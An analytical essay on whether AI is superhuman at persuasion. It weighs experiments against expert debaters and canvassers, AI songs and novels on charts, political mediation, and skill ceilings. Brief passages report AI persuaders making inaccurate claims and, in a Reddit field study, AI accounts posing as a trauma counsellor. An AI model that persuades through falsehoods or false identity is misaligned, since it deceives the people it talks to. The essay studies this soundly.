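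Persuasion can be superhuman even if no judge recognises it. Hume wrote that the object of eloquence is to persuade, and a message can do that without anyone being able to see why. An AI system's messages could be more persuasive than any human's and still look unremarkable to every campaign professional who read them. A developer who relied on those professionals to spot a dangerous persuader would probably miss it, whereas a controlled experiment could measure the effect directly.

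## Persuasion measured by how far people change their minds

Most controlled experiments on persuasion use the same design. A listener rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks to a persuader, and then rates it again. Researchers randomly assign listeners to persuaders, and a control group talks about something else. If the listeners who hear the argument move from 40 to 52 on average, while the control group moves from 40 to 42, the persuader's effect is 10 points, because 2 of the 12 points would have come without any argument.

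Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference must come from the conversations or from chance. But listeners may guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly. This inflates every persuader's effect, since the control group heard no argument to agree with. It should mostly cancel out when researchers compare two persuaders, so the gap between an AI and a human is more trustworthy than the size of either effect. The design also treats a move from 45 to 55 as equal to a move from 80 to 90, the same assumption of equal steps that a critic makes when adding up a novel's scores.

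### The earlier record

Until recently, experiments that directly compared AI and human persuaders showed no clear difference between them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling et al., 2025) pooled such experiments and found a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the central estimate is an AI advantage of half a point, and the upper limit is about 2.3 points.

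The results behind the average varied a good deal. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the average covered seven studies from 2023 to 2025, and that results depended mostly on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions under which models are more persuasive than people who have an incentive to succeed.

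Conversation seems to make AI more persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on average. Depending on the model, this was 41% to 52% more than with a single written message.

### AI against expert humans

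The contest between AI and coached debaters was part of a larger project. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They recruited the listeners through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. The first three experiments covered ten UK policies, each stated with a drawback, such as raising the state pension age even if people in demanding jobs have to work into their late sixties.

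Software randomly matched each arriving listener with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The two sides took turns in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were told to supply plenty of information because earlier research had found this the most effective strategy. The last column below shows how many more points the AI moved listeners than each human group did.

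| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific participants | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, after about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
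| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to help the humans perform well. Experts prepared their issues in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The coaching tool showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters was only half a point smaller.

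Despite their experience, the canvassers trailed the AI by more than the debaters did, possibly because they had learned their trade by talking to people in person, and typing to a stranger is a different task. They may therefore be a weaker comparison here than their occupation suggests.

To estimate each group's effect, the researchers fitted a model of roughly this form:

- Second rating = first rating × *b* + effects of the issue, the persuader's group, earlier conversations, the individual listener and the individual persuader + chance

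The table compares the effect of each group. The term for each listener matters because many people took part more than once. About 5% of matched listeners left before giving a second rating, and in the first two experiments the dropout rate depended on the kind of partner they had. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's leads under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and the AI stayed ahead.

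The same approach produced the estimates for individual persuaders, in which the best human fell four points short of the AI. These estimates are weaker evidence than the group averages because the target was about 1,000 conversations per human group, or roughly two dozen per debater. With a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically move a debater's average by about 5 points in either direction. To reduce this noise, models with a separate term for each persuader usually pull individual estimates towards the group's average, which would make an exceptional debater look less exceptional than she was. The AI clearly beat the debaters as a group and probably beat the best of them, but two dozen conversations are too few to rule out that one debater was just as good.

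### One pound for charity

People can change their opinions without acting on them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at producing political action. Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Each listener talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

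According to the June 2026 version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2p per listener compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4p. The difference of 10.8p has a 95% interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. More of the AI's listeners donated, and those who did gave more.

The first version of the paper describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the abstract of the November revision raises this to more than three times. Neither ratio deserves much weight, and the difference in pence is much more reliable. In the June figures, the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere between zero and 12.8p, and dividing by such an uncertain number gives an even more uncertain result.

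A bigger problem is how little money was at stake. Listeners in the experiment were deciding about a pound that the researchers had just offered them, whereas the canvassing team's earlier fundraising had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary donations. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage can extend to an action, at least when the action involves no more than a pound.

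Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques in a questionnaire, although its instructions covered only one, explaining what a donation achieves. The AI may have used the other six unprompted, or people who have just decided to give may think well of whoever persuaded them.

### Is speed part of the ability?

Throughput is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. To test whether it mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace, with targets of 51 words per message and a 92-second wait. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it daily until the average message length matched the target. Slowing the AI persuaders produced the tie with the coached debaters.

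Several commentators think the unrestricted contest is the one that counts. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits "artificial constraints", and Linch calls them handicaps. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) attributes the AI's success largely to how much it knows and how quickly it uses that knowledge. There is a good case for counting both knowledge and speed. Stockfish is considered better than any grandmaster, even though it would lose if it could examine only as many positions as a person can. People also admire quick thinking in human debaters. And a definition of superhuman ability that excluded speed would leave out one of the main advantages people expect machines to have. Clark summarises a Google DeepMind paper that lists faster input and output among the strengths of digital minds.

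The case against is that the humans were slow partly because of the experiment's rules. They could not paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI, or type while waiting for a reply. They wrote about 30 words a minute, while people can speak several times as fast. Speech would also slow the AI down, since listeners can follow only so fast. Its average 294-word reply would take around two minutes to say aloud. The AI's lead might therefore shrink a good deal in a spoken conversation, even though neither side's skill had changed. Hackenburg and colleagues add that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in person, though they cite studies in which video and attentive listening added little.

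Speed seems to count as part of the ability whenever the setting named in the claim allows it. An AI can fairly be called superhuman at persuading people by text chat even if its advantage comes from typing fast. But a claim about persuasion in general can't rest on that advantage, which may disappear when the two sides speak. At equal length and speed, the AI tied with world-class debaters who had studied its methods, so the quality of its persuasion was high-human rather than superhuman on Arbital's scale.

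Slowing the AI may have changed more than its throughput. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of how human-like it seemed rose by 7.5. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that seeming more human could make an AI less persuasive. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

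Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI, but some may have guessed it was an AI from its long, almost instant replies. If they then stopped arguing, part of the AI's lead came from seeming like a machine, and the slower version lost that advantage too. Tomaino's finding also suggests that telling listeners they were talking to an AI could have increased its lead, at least on subjects that people don't care much about.

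### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it supplied. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero.

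Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the AI gained 4.1 points between the slow and fast versions. If claims explain all of that gain, each doubling adds about 2.5 points. An AI that made 74 claims would then gain about another 2.5 points, provided the reader kept reading.

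These calculations can't prove that facts were responsible, because the researchers randomly varied speed and length together, which changed the number of claims along with much else. The earlier experiment with 42,000 people provides better evidence because it compared different instructions to the models. As Felix Simon reports, models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the listener made little difference.

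The number of claims affected persuasion much more than their accuracy did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. In the experiment with 42,000 people, the AI's most persuasive arguments tended to be its least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was told to concentrate on facts rather than on tactics such as storytelling.

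The attitude scale differs from a win condition because a persuader in these experiments gets full credit for a false statistic if the listener believes it, whereas a chess player can't win with an illegal move. Someone who thinks of persuasion as giving people good reasons would want to subtract those points, which could change the ranking of the models. The AI might still beat the humans by this stricter standard, since some of the models were also more accurate, but a 0–100 rating of agreement can't show whether it would.

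### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their listeners to answer the same questions again. A median of 10 months had passed since the first two experiments and 5 months since the third. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

| | Straight after | 5–10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
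| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

Both sides lost most of what they had gained. The AI kept a larger share of its gain, but its lead shrank to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Listeners in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and by then the effect on donations was too small to detect. The main experiments were planned and registered in advance but the follow-up was not, so its results deserve somewhat less confidence.

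If success had been measured by lasting change, the AI would have won by much less. But the follow-up tested a single conversation, and many people talk to an AI every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. They also point out that, outside a paid study, it is hard to get someone to spend 14 minutes reading one side's arguments.

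### How often the AI would win a single conversation

The AI's lead is a difference between averages, and individual listeners vary far more than that. Take one random listener who talked to the AI and another who talked to an elite debater. If individual shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then:

- Chance that the AI's listener moved further = Φ(lead / (*s* × √2))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and √2 appears because both conversations contribute variation. With a lead of 4.6 points and *s* = 25, the value in brackets is 4.6/35.4, or 0.13, and the chance is 55%. Judging by the experiments' margins of error, *s* may be closer to 20, which would raise the chance only to 56%. The AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points, but would come out ahead in only about 59% of such pairs. So an AI can have a higher average than every human in an experiment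 and still win only slightly more than half of individual comparisons.

Each pair involves two different listeners, so the 55% isn't the chance that the AI would have beaten the debater with the same person. If the AI would have moved every listener exactly 4.6 points further than the debater, it would win every time with the same person, but still only 55% of the time across random pairs. The same averages could also occur if the debater would have done better with four listeners in every ten. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody can have both conversations for the first time.

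The AI's advantage becomes far more reliable over many conversations, because luck averages out. The table is based on an assumed 4.6-point lead, *s* = 25 and different listeners for each side.

| Conversations on each side | Chance that the AI's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

The same lead is worth about 36 Elo points if a contest is one conversation and about 390 if it is a hundred. A "weakly superhuman" AI on Yudkowsky's scale should always beat an ordinary person. The AI falls well short of this when judged by single conversations, because it often does worse than an ordinary person, but it meets the standard against the people in these experiments when judged by batches of a thousand. The first row of the table is relevant to someone trying to change one particular mind, and the last row to someone running a national campaign.

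### The claim that the experiments support

The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. Leading AI models, writing at their own speed, changed paid participants' stated opinions more on average than any of the five groups of human strangers did. The conversations were typed, lasted about 15 minutes and covered ten UK policy questions, and opinions were measured straight afterwards. A similar claim holds for persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus, but only against one firm's canvassers.

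Whether to call this superhuman persuasion is partly a choice of words, and the people closest to the work have chosen differently. Hackenburg presented early results in March 2026 in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion", but the title of the later paper refers only to "expert humans". The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research, limits the finding to "short text conversations" in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

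Tadepalli calls the models superhuman "on paper" but describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because the listeners had agreed to pay attention and probably didn't hold their views very strongly. The human persuaders had the same willing listeners, so this criticism doesn't undermine the AI's lead within the experiments. But the lead is weaker evidence about persuading stubborn or distracted people, with whom different skills might matter.

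In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, deceiving people and starting movements. Linch reserves "superhuman" for systems that are meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, such as Bill Clinton in politics and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Linch places mid-2026 models between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, and between ordinary people and professionals elsewhere, partly because the laboratory results have had so little visible effect on the world. The attitude experiments can't contradict this estimate, because they measure only one dimension, the change of opinion after one chat, and nobody has measured Clinton on it.

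## Elections, sales and prizes as measures of ability

Clinton's reputation as a persuader comes from elections rather than experiments, and the reputations of musicians and novelists come from sales and prizes. Elections and sales charts seem the closest thing to a win condition outside games, because both produce an official count. They also test skills that a 14-minute chat does not, such as getting noticed. A sceptic can reasonably ask what success AI has had by these measures, outside the laboratory.

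### Why the best do not always win

Success in the world depends partly on ability, but four things weaken the connection: few repetitions, luck, unequal resources, and contests that reward something other than the ability being measured.

Stockfish and Reckless played 100 games in a single final, while a busy politician might run in ten elections in a lifetime. If 100 politicians each had an even chance in every election, five or six would win at least eight out of ten by luck alone. Suppose one candidate is better and wins 60% of the time against equally placed rivals. A researcher would need about 190 elections to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that candidate from one who wins half the time, by the usual statistical standard.

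Competitors in elections and sales also start on unequal terms, unlike chess players, who start with the same pieces. Candidates have different budgets, parties and districts, and a famous novelist's new book gets reviews and shop displays that a first novel doesn't. When an AI song outsells a human one, the reason may be the song itself, the promoter's money or a recommendation algorithm.

Even a fair and repeated contest can measure the wrong thing. A demagogue may win office with promises that no government could keep, and a bad novel may outsell a good one because it has a celebrity's name on the cover. Someone who judges politicians by how well they govern, or novels by how good they are, has no reason to accept votes or sales as a measure of ability.

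### The same songs in eight markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to rerun a song's release to see how much of its success was luck, which nobody can do in ordinary life. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

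The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so any large difference between them had to come from chance and from people following one another.

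The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts got a single column with the most popular song at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

In both versions, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap in a song's market share between every pair of worlds. For example, if a song had 2% of downloads in four worlds and 6% in the other four, 16 of the 28 pairs would differ by 4 points and the rest would not differ, for an average of 2.3 points. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second version.

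Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because this measure of quality is itself a measure of popularity, the experiment shows how far success can depart from what people choose on their own, but not whether their taste was good.

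False information about popularity can have a similar effect. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment, with 12,207 people, that reversed the songs' true popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not stay reversed.

Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in a real market, with its advertising, critics and recommendations from friends, than in their experiment. So a single hit is weak evidence of exceptional ability. It suggests that the song isn't terrible, but a middling song can also become a hit. A long run of hits would be much better evidence, as long as someone also counted the flops. Repeated failure would be informative too, because the best songs in the experiment rarely did badly.

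### AI songs on the charts

AI songs reached several music charts between late 2025 and late 2026, but some charts are much easier to top than others. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated* explains that few people still buy digital songs, so a few thousand purchases can put a song first. The song did not appear on the daily country streaming charts on Spotify and Apple Music. Heise's *Walk My Walk* notes that Billboard calls Breaking Rust "AI-assisted" and names a human songwriter.

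In April 2026, "Celebrate Me", by an AI artist called IngaRose, topped the global iTunes chart, according to Pulse's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). That chart also counts downloads. A small newsletter, Generative AI Art (2026), identifies the person behind IngaRose as a South Carolina producer who had already succeeded with another AI artist.

Billboard's Hot 100, which counts streams and radio play as well as sales, is harder to enter. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 in 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated…* (2026) reports strong evidence that an AI program called Treblo generated the song, including a result of "Very likely Treblo" from the company's own detector. Fenix Flexin had denied it. If the evidence is right, an AI song reached the chart with the help of an established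 artist's name. Stereogum's writer thought the song "genuinely terrible", so it may also have succeeded without being good.

An Australian producer's cover of "Like a Prayer", with AI-generated vocals and drums, reached number two on the music industry's chart of Australian singles and spent 16 weeks in the top 20, according to Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. But the song was already a hit for Madonna, so the cover's success is weak evidence that AI can write a hit.

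The most impressive case is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a Korean rock ballad by the project MEOMURU. The project had no established fans or television promotion, but the song spread through short videos and reached number one on Melon's Top 100, Korea's most closely watched chart, on 13 November 2026. It stayed there for more than a week, and The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) reports that the project then won a music show.

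Two professional songwriters with more than a decade of experience made the song. They developed the idea, wrote the lyrics, and used an AI program called Suno to create the melody, arrangement and vocals (Pyo, 2026, *AI music tops local chart*). They then refined the melody and chords and corrected unnatural Korean in the vocals. The lyrics, about the gap between childhood hopes and adult life, were a large part of the song's appeal to people in their 30s and 40s.

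The ballad shows that people working with AI can make a song that beats the others on a major chart, but not how well Suno would have done alone or how well the same two people would have done without it. In The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), the music critic Park Hee-a concludes that the public can no longer tell AI music from human music. That would make AI music about as good as human music to those listeners, not better.

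Music charts may soon be an even poorer measure of what AI can do alone. Melon and its main Korean rivals already reject songs made entirely from prompts. In Australia, humans must now have written a charting song and performed its lead vocal and main instruments. The international record industry's new principles require charting songs to be "substantially human made", although Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* notes that nobody has fully defined the phrase. Chess organisers have good reasons to keep engines out of human tournaments, but engines can still play each other, or play people at odds. Music has no equivalent contest for measuring how far ahead an excluded machine is.

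### Books and literary prizes

Sales of individual books raise the same problems, but a large sample can include books that failed. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 14,419 self-published novels released between 2023 and early 2026, ran AI-detection software on the full texts and matched the novels to sales records.

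| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| More than 25% of the text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

The remaining books contained smaller amounts of AI text. On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none. Its chance of reaching the top group was about 2.7%, compared with 6.2% for a book with none.

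An author can make up for those odds by publishing more. If each book's chances were independent, someone who released 20 books with substantial AI text would have a 42% chance of getting at least one into the top group, compared with 6% for someone who wrote a single book unaided. One romance novelist reportedly released more than 200 books under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per book. She told The Guardian that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least monthly, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

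Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI can reshape the market through scale rather than quality. The averages fit that conclusion, but they combine books from several years, and AI has improved quickly. Books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sales in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. They also made up 31% of new entries to the sample's top 25 in each genre. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Better models, better-known authors and the growing number of these books could all have contributed to the rise.

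A few books have done much better than that. *Daggermouth*, a romance set in a surveillance state, spent months on the USA Today bestseller list and earned its author a seven-figure deal with Simon & Schuster. It was also the most popular of the sampled books that the software flagged as containing substantial AI text, according to an article by Will Oremus of The Atlantic, published in Arabic by Annabaa as *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*. Detection software can be wrong, and its results don't show who thought of the plot or how heavily someone edited the text.

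Experts have also faced uncertainty about whether writers used AI. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) describes a debut crime novel by Jerry Falade that attracted bids from 14 American publishers and a deal worth more than $2 million. The deal collapsed after his agents raised concerns about AI, though Falade says he used it only for research. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the journalist Vauhini Vara claimed that the winner of the Caine Prize, a leading award for African short stories, had used AI to write his story.

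If Vara is right, a story written partly or wholly by AI impressed a serious jury. But a prize is a single decision by a few people who can usually discuss the entries and influence each other, so it lacks the safeguards of consensual assessment. The jury also ranks only submitted stories. A win would place one story above its competitors that year, but wouldn't show that the program could do it again.

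Researchers could run a better test, based on Music Lab, by putting songs by AI and by leading songwriters on the same site under invented names, with the download counts hidden. They would need many songs from each side and a rule for how much people could edit the AI's work. The results would measure how much listeners liked the songs, without the luck and promotion that affect a chart.

### Which political skills have a score

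Political ability is really several abilities, and a person can be good at one and bad at another. Some have a usable measure.

| Skill | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Winning votes | Election results; randomised tests of messages | Few elections; unequal money and districts |
| Bargaining | Value of the deal, when an experimenter sets the payoffs | Real negotiators hide what they would have accepted |
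| Finding common ground | How strongly people on each side endorse a joint statement | People can endorse a vague statement and still disagree |
| Governing | Incomes, health, crime and so on | No agreed weights, and no second run of the same years |

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's test of the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question, and the system drafts statements that the whole group might accept. The members criticise the drafts, and the system revises them.

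The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, whereas people who only read each other's opinions stayed as divided as before. The system therefore did better than the human mediators in the experiment, but the experiment did not compare it with the world's best diplomats.

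Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a policy, because nobody has to give up money or power. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models help people deliberate. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Two groups could endorse statements that score equally well, even if only one group came away trusting its opponents enough to work with them.

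Governing is the hardest ability to score. Even if an AI won votes, struck bargains and drafted popular compromises, people could still disagree about whether it governed well.

### The gap between the laboratory and the world

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed listeners' opinions more than expert humans did. Tadepalli argues that persuasion this strong should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026 but wasn't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending but lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds, voters should have swung to the Republicans late, and the polls should have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

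Some campaigns also used AI chatbots to text voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who did kept talking for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that foreign influence campaigns have had little success with AI. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, from 2024, described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely a campaign spreads.

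The election result is weak evidence about the advertisements, because nobody assigned them at random. Republicans might have lost by even more without them. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to try something new, which would make the advertisements look less effective than they are. And if an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, the October polls would already have reflected the change, and there would have been no late swing.

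The advertisements also differ from what the experiments tested. They are one-way messages, and AI persuades better in conversation. Even when a campaign used AI to make an advertisement, a human strategist may have decided what it should say.

The chatbots are a closer match, but they reached too few people to affect a national result. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, all of whom go on to vote. At the reported rates, 17,000 reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 stay for an hour. Even if all 3,400 switched sides, the margin would move by only 0.7 percentage points, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. So even an extraordinarily persuasive chatbot would not have shown up in the results that Tadepalli examines.

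It is also unclear whether 1.7% is a bad response rate. To find out, a campaign would need human volunteers to text a random half of the same list. The evidence from influence campaigns has different weaknesses. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and the first report describes much older models.

Tadepalli's evidence supports a narrower claim, that nobody has yet turned the laboratory results into a visible advantage in an election. He argues that experiments remove the hardest part, getting people's attention, because paid participants read what the AI writes, whereas a canvasser has to keep someone from closing the door.

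Felix Simon also calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He writes that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI conversations would cost a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. With $10 million, a campaign could persuade about 100,000 voters by traditional methods and between 133,000 and 208,000 with AI. That advantage could decide a close election, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the near-zero cost of generating text.

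Linch tentatively places AI persuasion, broadly defined, between the median human and the median professional, based more on a general impression of AI's effects on the world than on the experiments. Linch also thinks that experiments may not show a model's full ability, partly because of ethical limits on what researchers can let it do.

One field experiment points the other way. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the same model's arguments for a similar task, it ranked around the 78th. The forum's users weren't paid to read the arguments, but they had asked for them, so they were still an easier audience than most. The AI also lied about its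 identity, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. Most human users presumably didn't, so deception may partly explain the 98th-percentile ranking.

A lack of visible effects is harder to interpret than Linch's ranking suggests. A median professional canvasser has no visible effect on a national election either. AI's effects should be easier to see if a campaign runs thousands of copies and people reply to them. Until that happens, the lack of effects may reflect how people have used AI as much as how persuasive it is.

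### Whether getting a hearing is part of the skill

Getting people to listen is part of persuasive ability when the persuader does it through skill. A good canvasser picks the right moment, opens with something that interests the person at the door, and notices when to stop. An AI without these skills would be a worse persuader in an ordinary sense of the word, however well it argued once someone was listening. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes capturing attention.

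People also get attention through money, fame or control of a platform. Anyone comparing people's abilities should hold these resources equal or state who had more. A dull speaker with a television network may change more minds than a brilliant one on a street corner, but that doesn't make the dull speaker better at persuasion.

An experiment could include the earned part by counting everyone the persuader approaches, including those who never answer:

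- Effect per person approached = share who engage × average effect on those who engage

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's average immediate effect was about 1.8 times that of the human persuaders. If that ratio held outside the laboratory, the humans would match the AI's total effect if people listened to them about 1.8 times as often. Nobody knows whether people would. Researchers could test this by giving both sides random halves of the same list of people, the same budget and the same channel, and then measuring the opinions of everyone in each half, whether or not they listened.

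In the paid experiments, AI was more persuasive than expert humans once a conversation had begun. Calling it "superhuman at persuasion" without qualification suggests that it would also do better when it had to get people's attention first, which remains unproven. But the attention gap could close without any improvement in skill. People already choose to consult AI assistants, so a developer that used its assistant to campaign wouldn't need to get them to start a conversation.

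## Whether persuasion and politics leave room above the best humans

AI's lead over expert persuaders was a few points on a 100-point scale. Whether better models could widen it to 20 or 40 points depends partly on the skill ceiling, the best performance any person or machine could achieve in a domain under given conditions. The ceiling is very low in tic-tac-toe and far above grandmaster level in chess. Nobody knows where it is in persuasion or politics, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

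### What can look like a ceiling

Luck can hide differences in skill without limiting how skilled a player can be. A beginner can beat a professional in one hand of poker, but the professional will be ahead after enough hands. Close results among humans can also mislead us about how much better a performance could be. The finalists in an Olympic 100 metres usually finish within a few tenths of a second of one another, but a motorcycle would be faster than all of them.

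A more skilled performer may also lose because it has too few ways to act. Leela plays much better chess than Jeffery Xiong, but it lost to him when it started without its queen. An AI that can only send text has a handicap too, because it can't buy its listener dinner or visit in person, and it knows only what people tell it or what it can look up.

A 2025 experiment found what looks like a ceiling of this last kind. Bocconi University reports that Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg and others had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on American political issues, then tested the messages on nearly 26,000 people. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the largest of the time. A message moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, about as much as one written by a human. The biggest models did only slightly better than models a tenth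 their size. Once a model could write a coherent message that kept to the subject, making it larger added almost nothing. The team estimated that going from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than one point.

But this ceiling applied to bigger models writing one short message, without special training in persuasion. In the later experiment with 42,000 people in the UK, conversations moved opinion much more than single messages did, so the format had been limiting how persuasive the models could be.

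Conversations don't seem to have reached a limit either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among listeners who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. About half of the opponents who talked to an AI still weren't persuaded. Some of them may have been impossible for anyone to persuade in 14 minutes, but we can't tell from the experiment how many.

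### The argument for a low ceiling

Sceptics on AI safety forums have argued that persuasion and politics leave little room above the best humans. They say that famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and nobody has done it repeatedly in different political settings, so what people call political genius may just be the right personality at the right moment. Sales seems similar, they argue, because above a fairly low standard, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and approaching a lot of them.

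The usual counterexample is Lyndon Johnson, whose biographer Robert Caro describes an extraordinary ability to win over other politicians. Johnson dominated the US Senate and later, as president, got major civil rights laws through Congress. The jobs were different, but they were in the same city and involved many of the same people, so his case only partly answers the sceptics. A better reply is that hardly anyone gets the chance to pass their test. No country invites foreign politicians to run in its elections, so the record would look much the same whether or not great political talent carried over to new settings.

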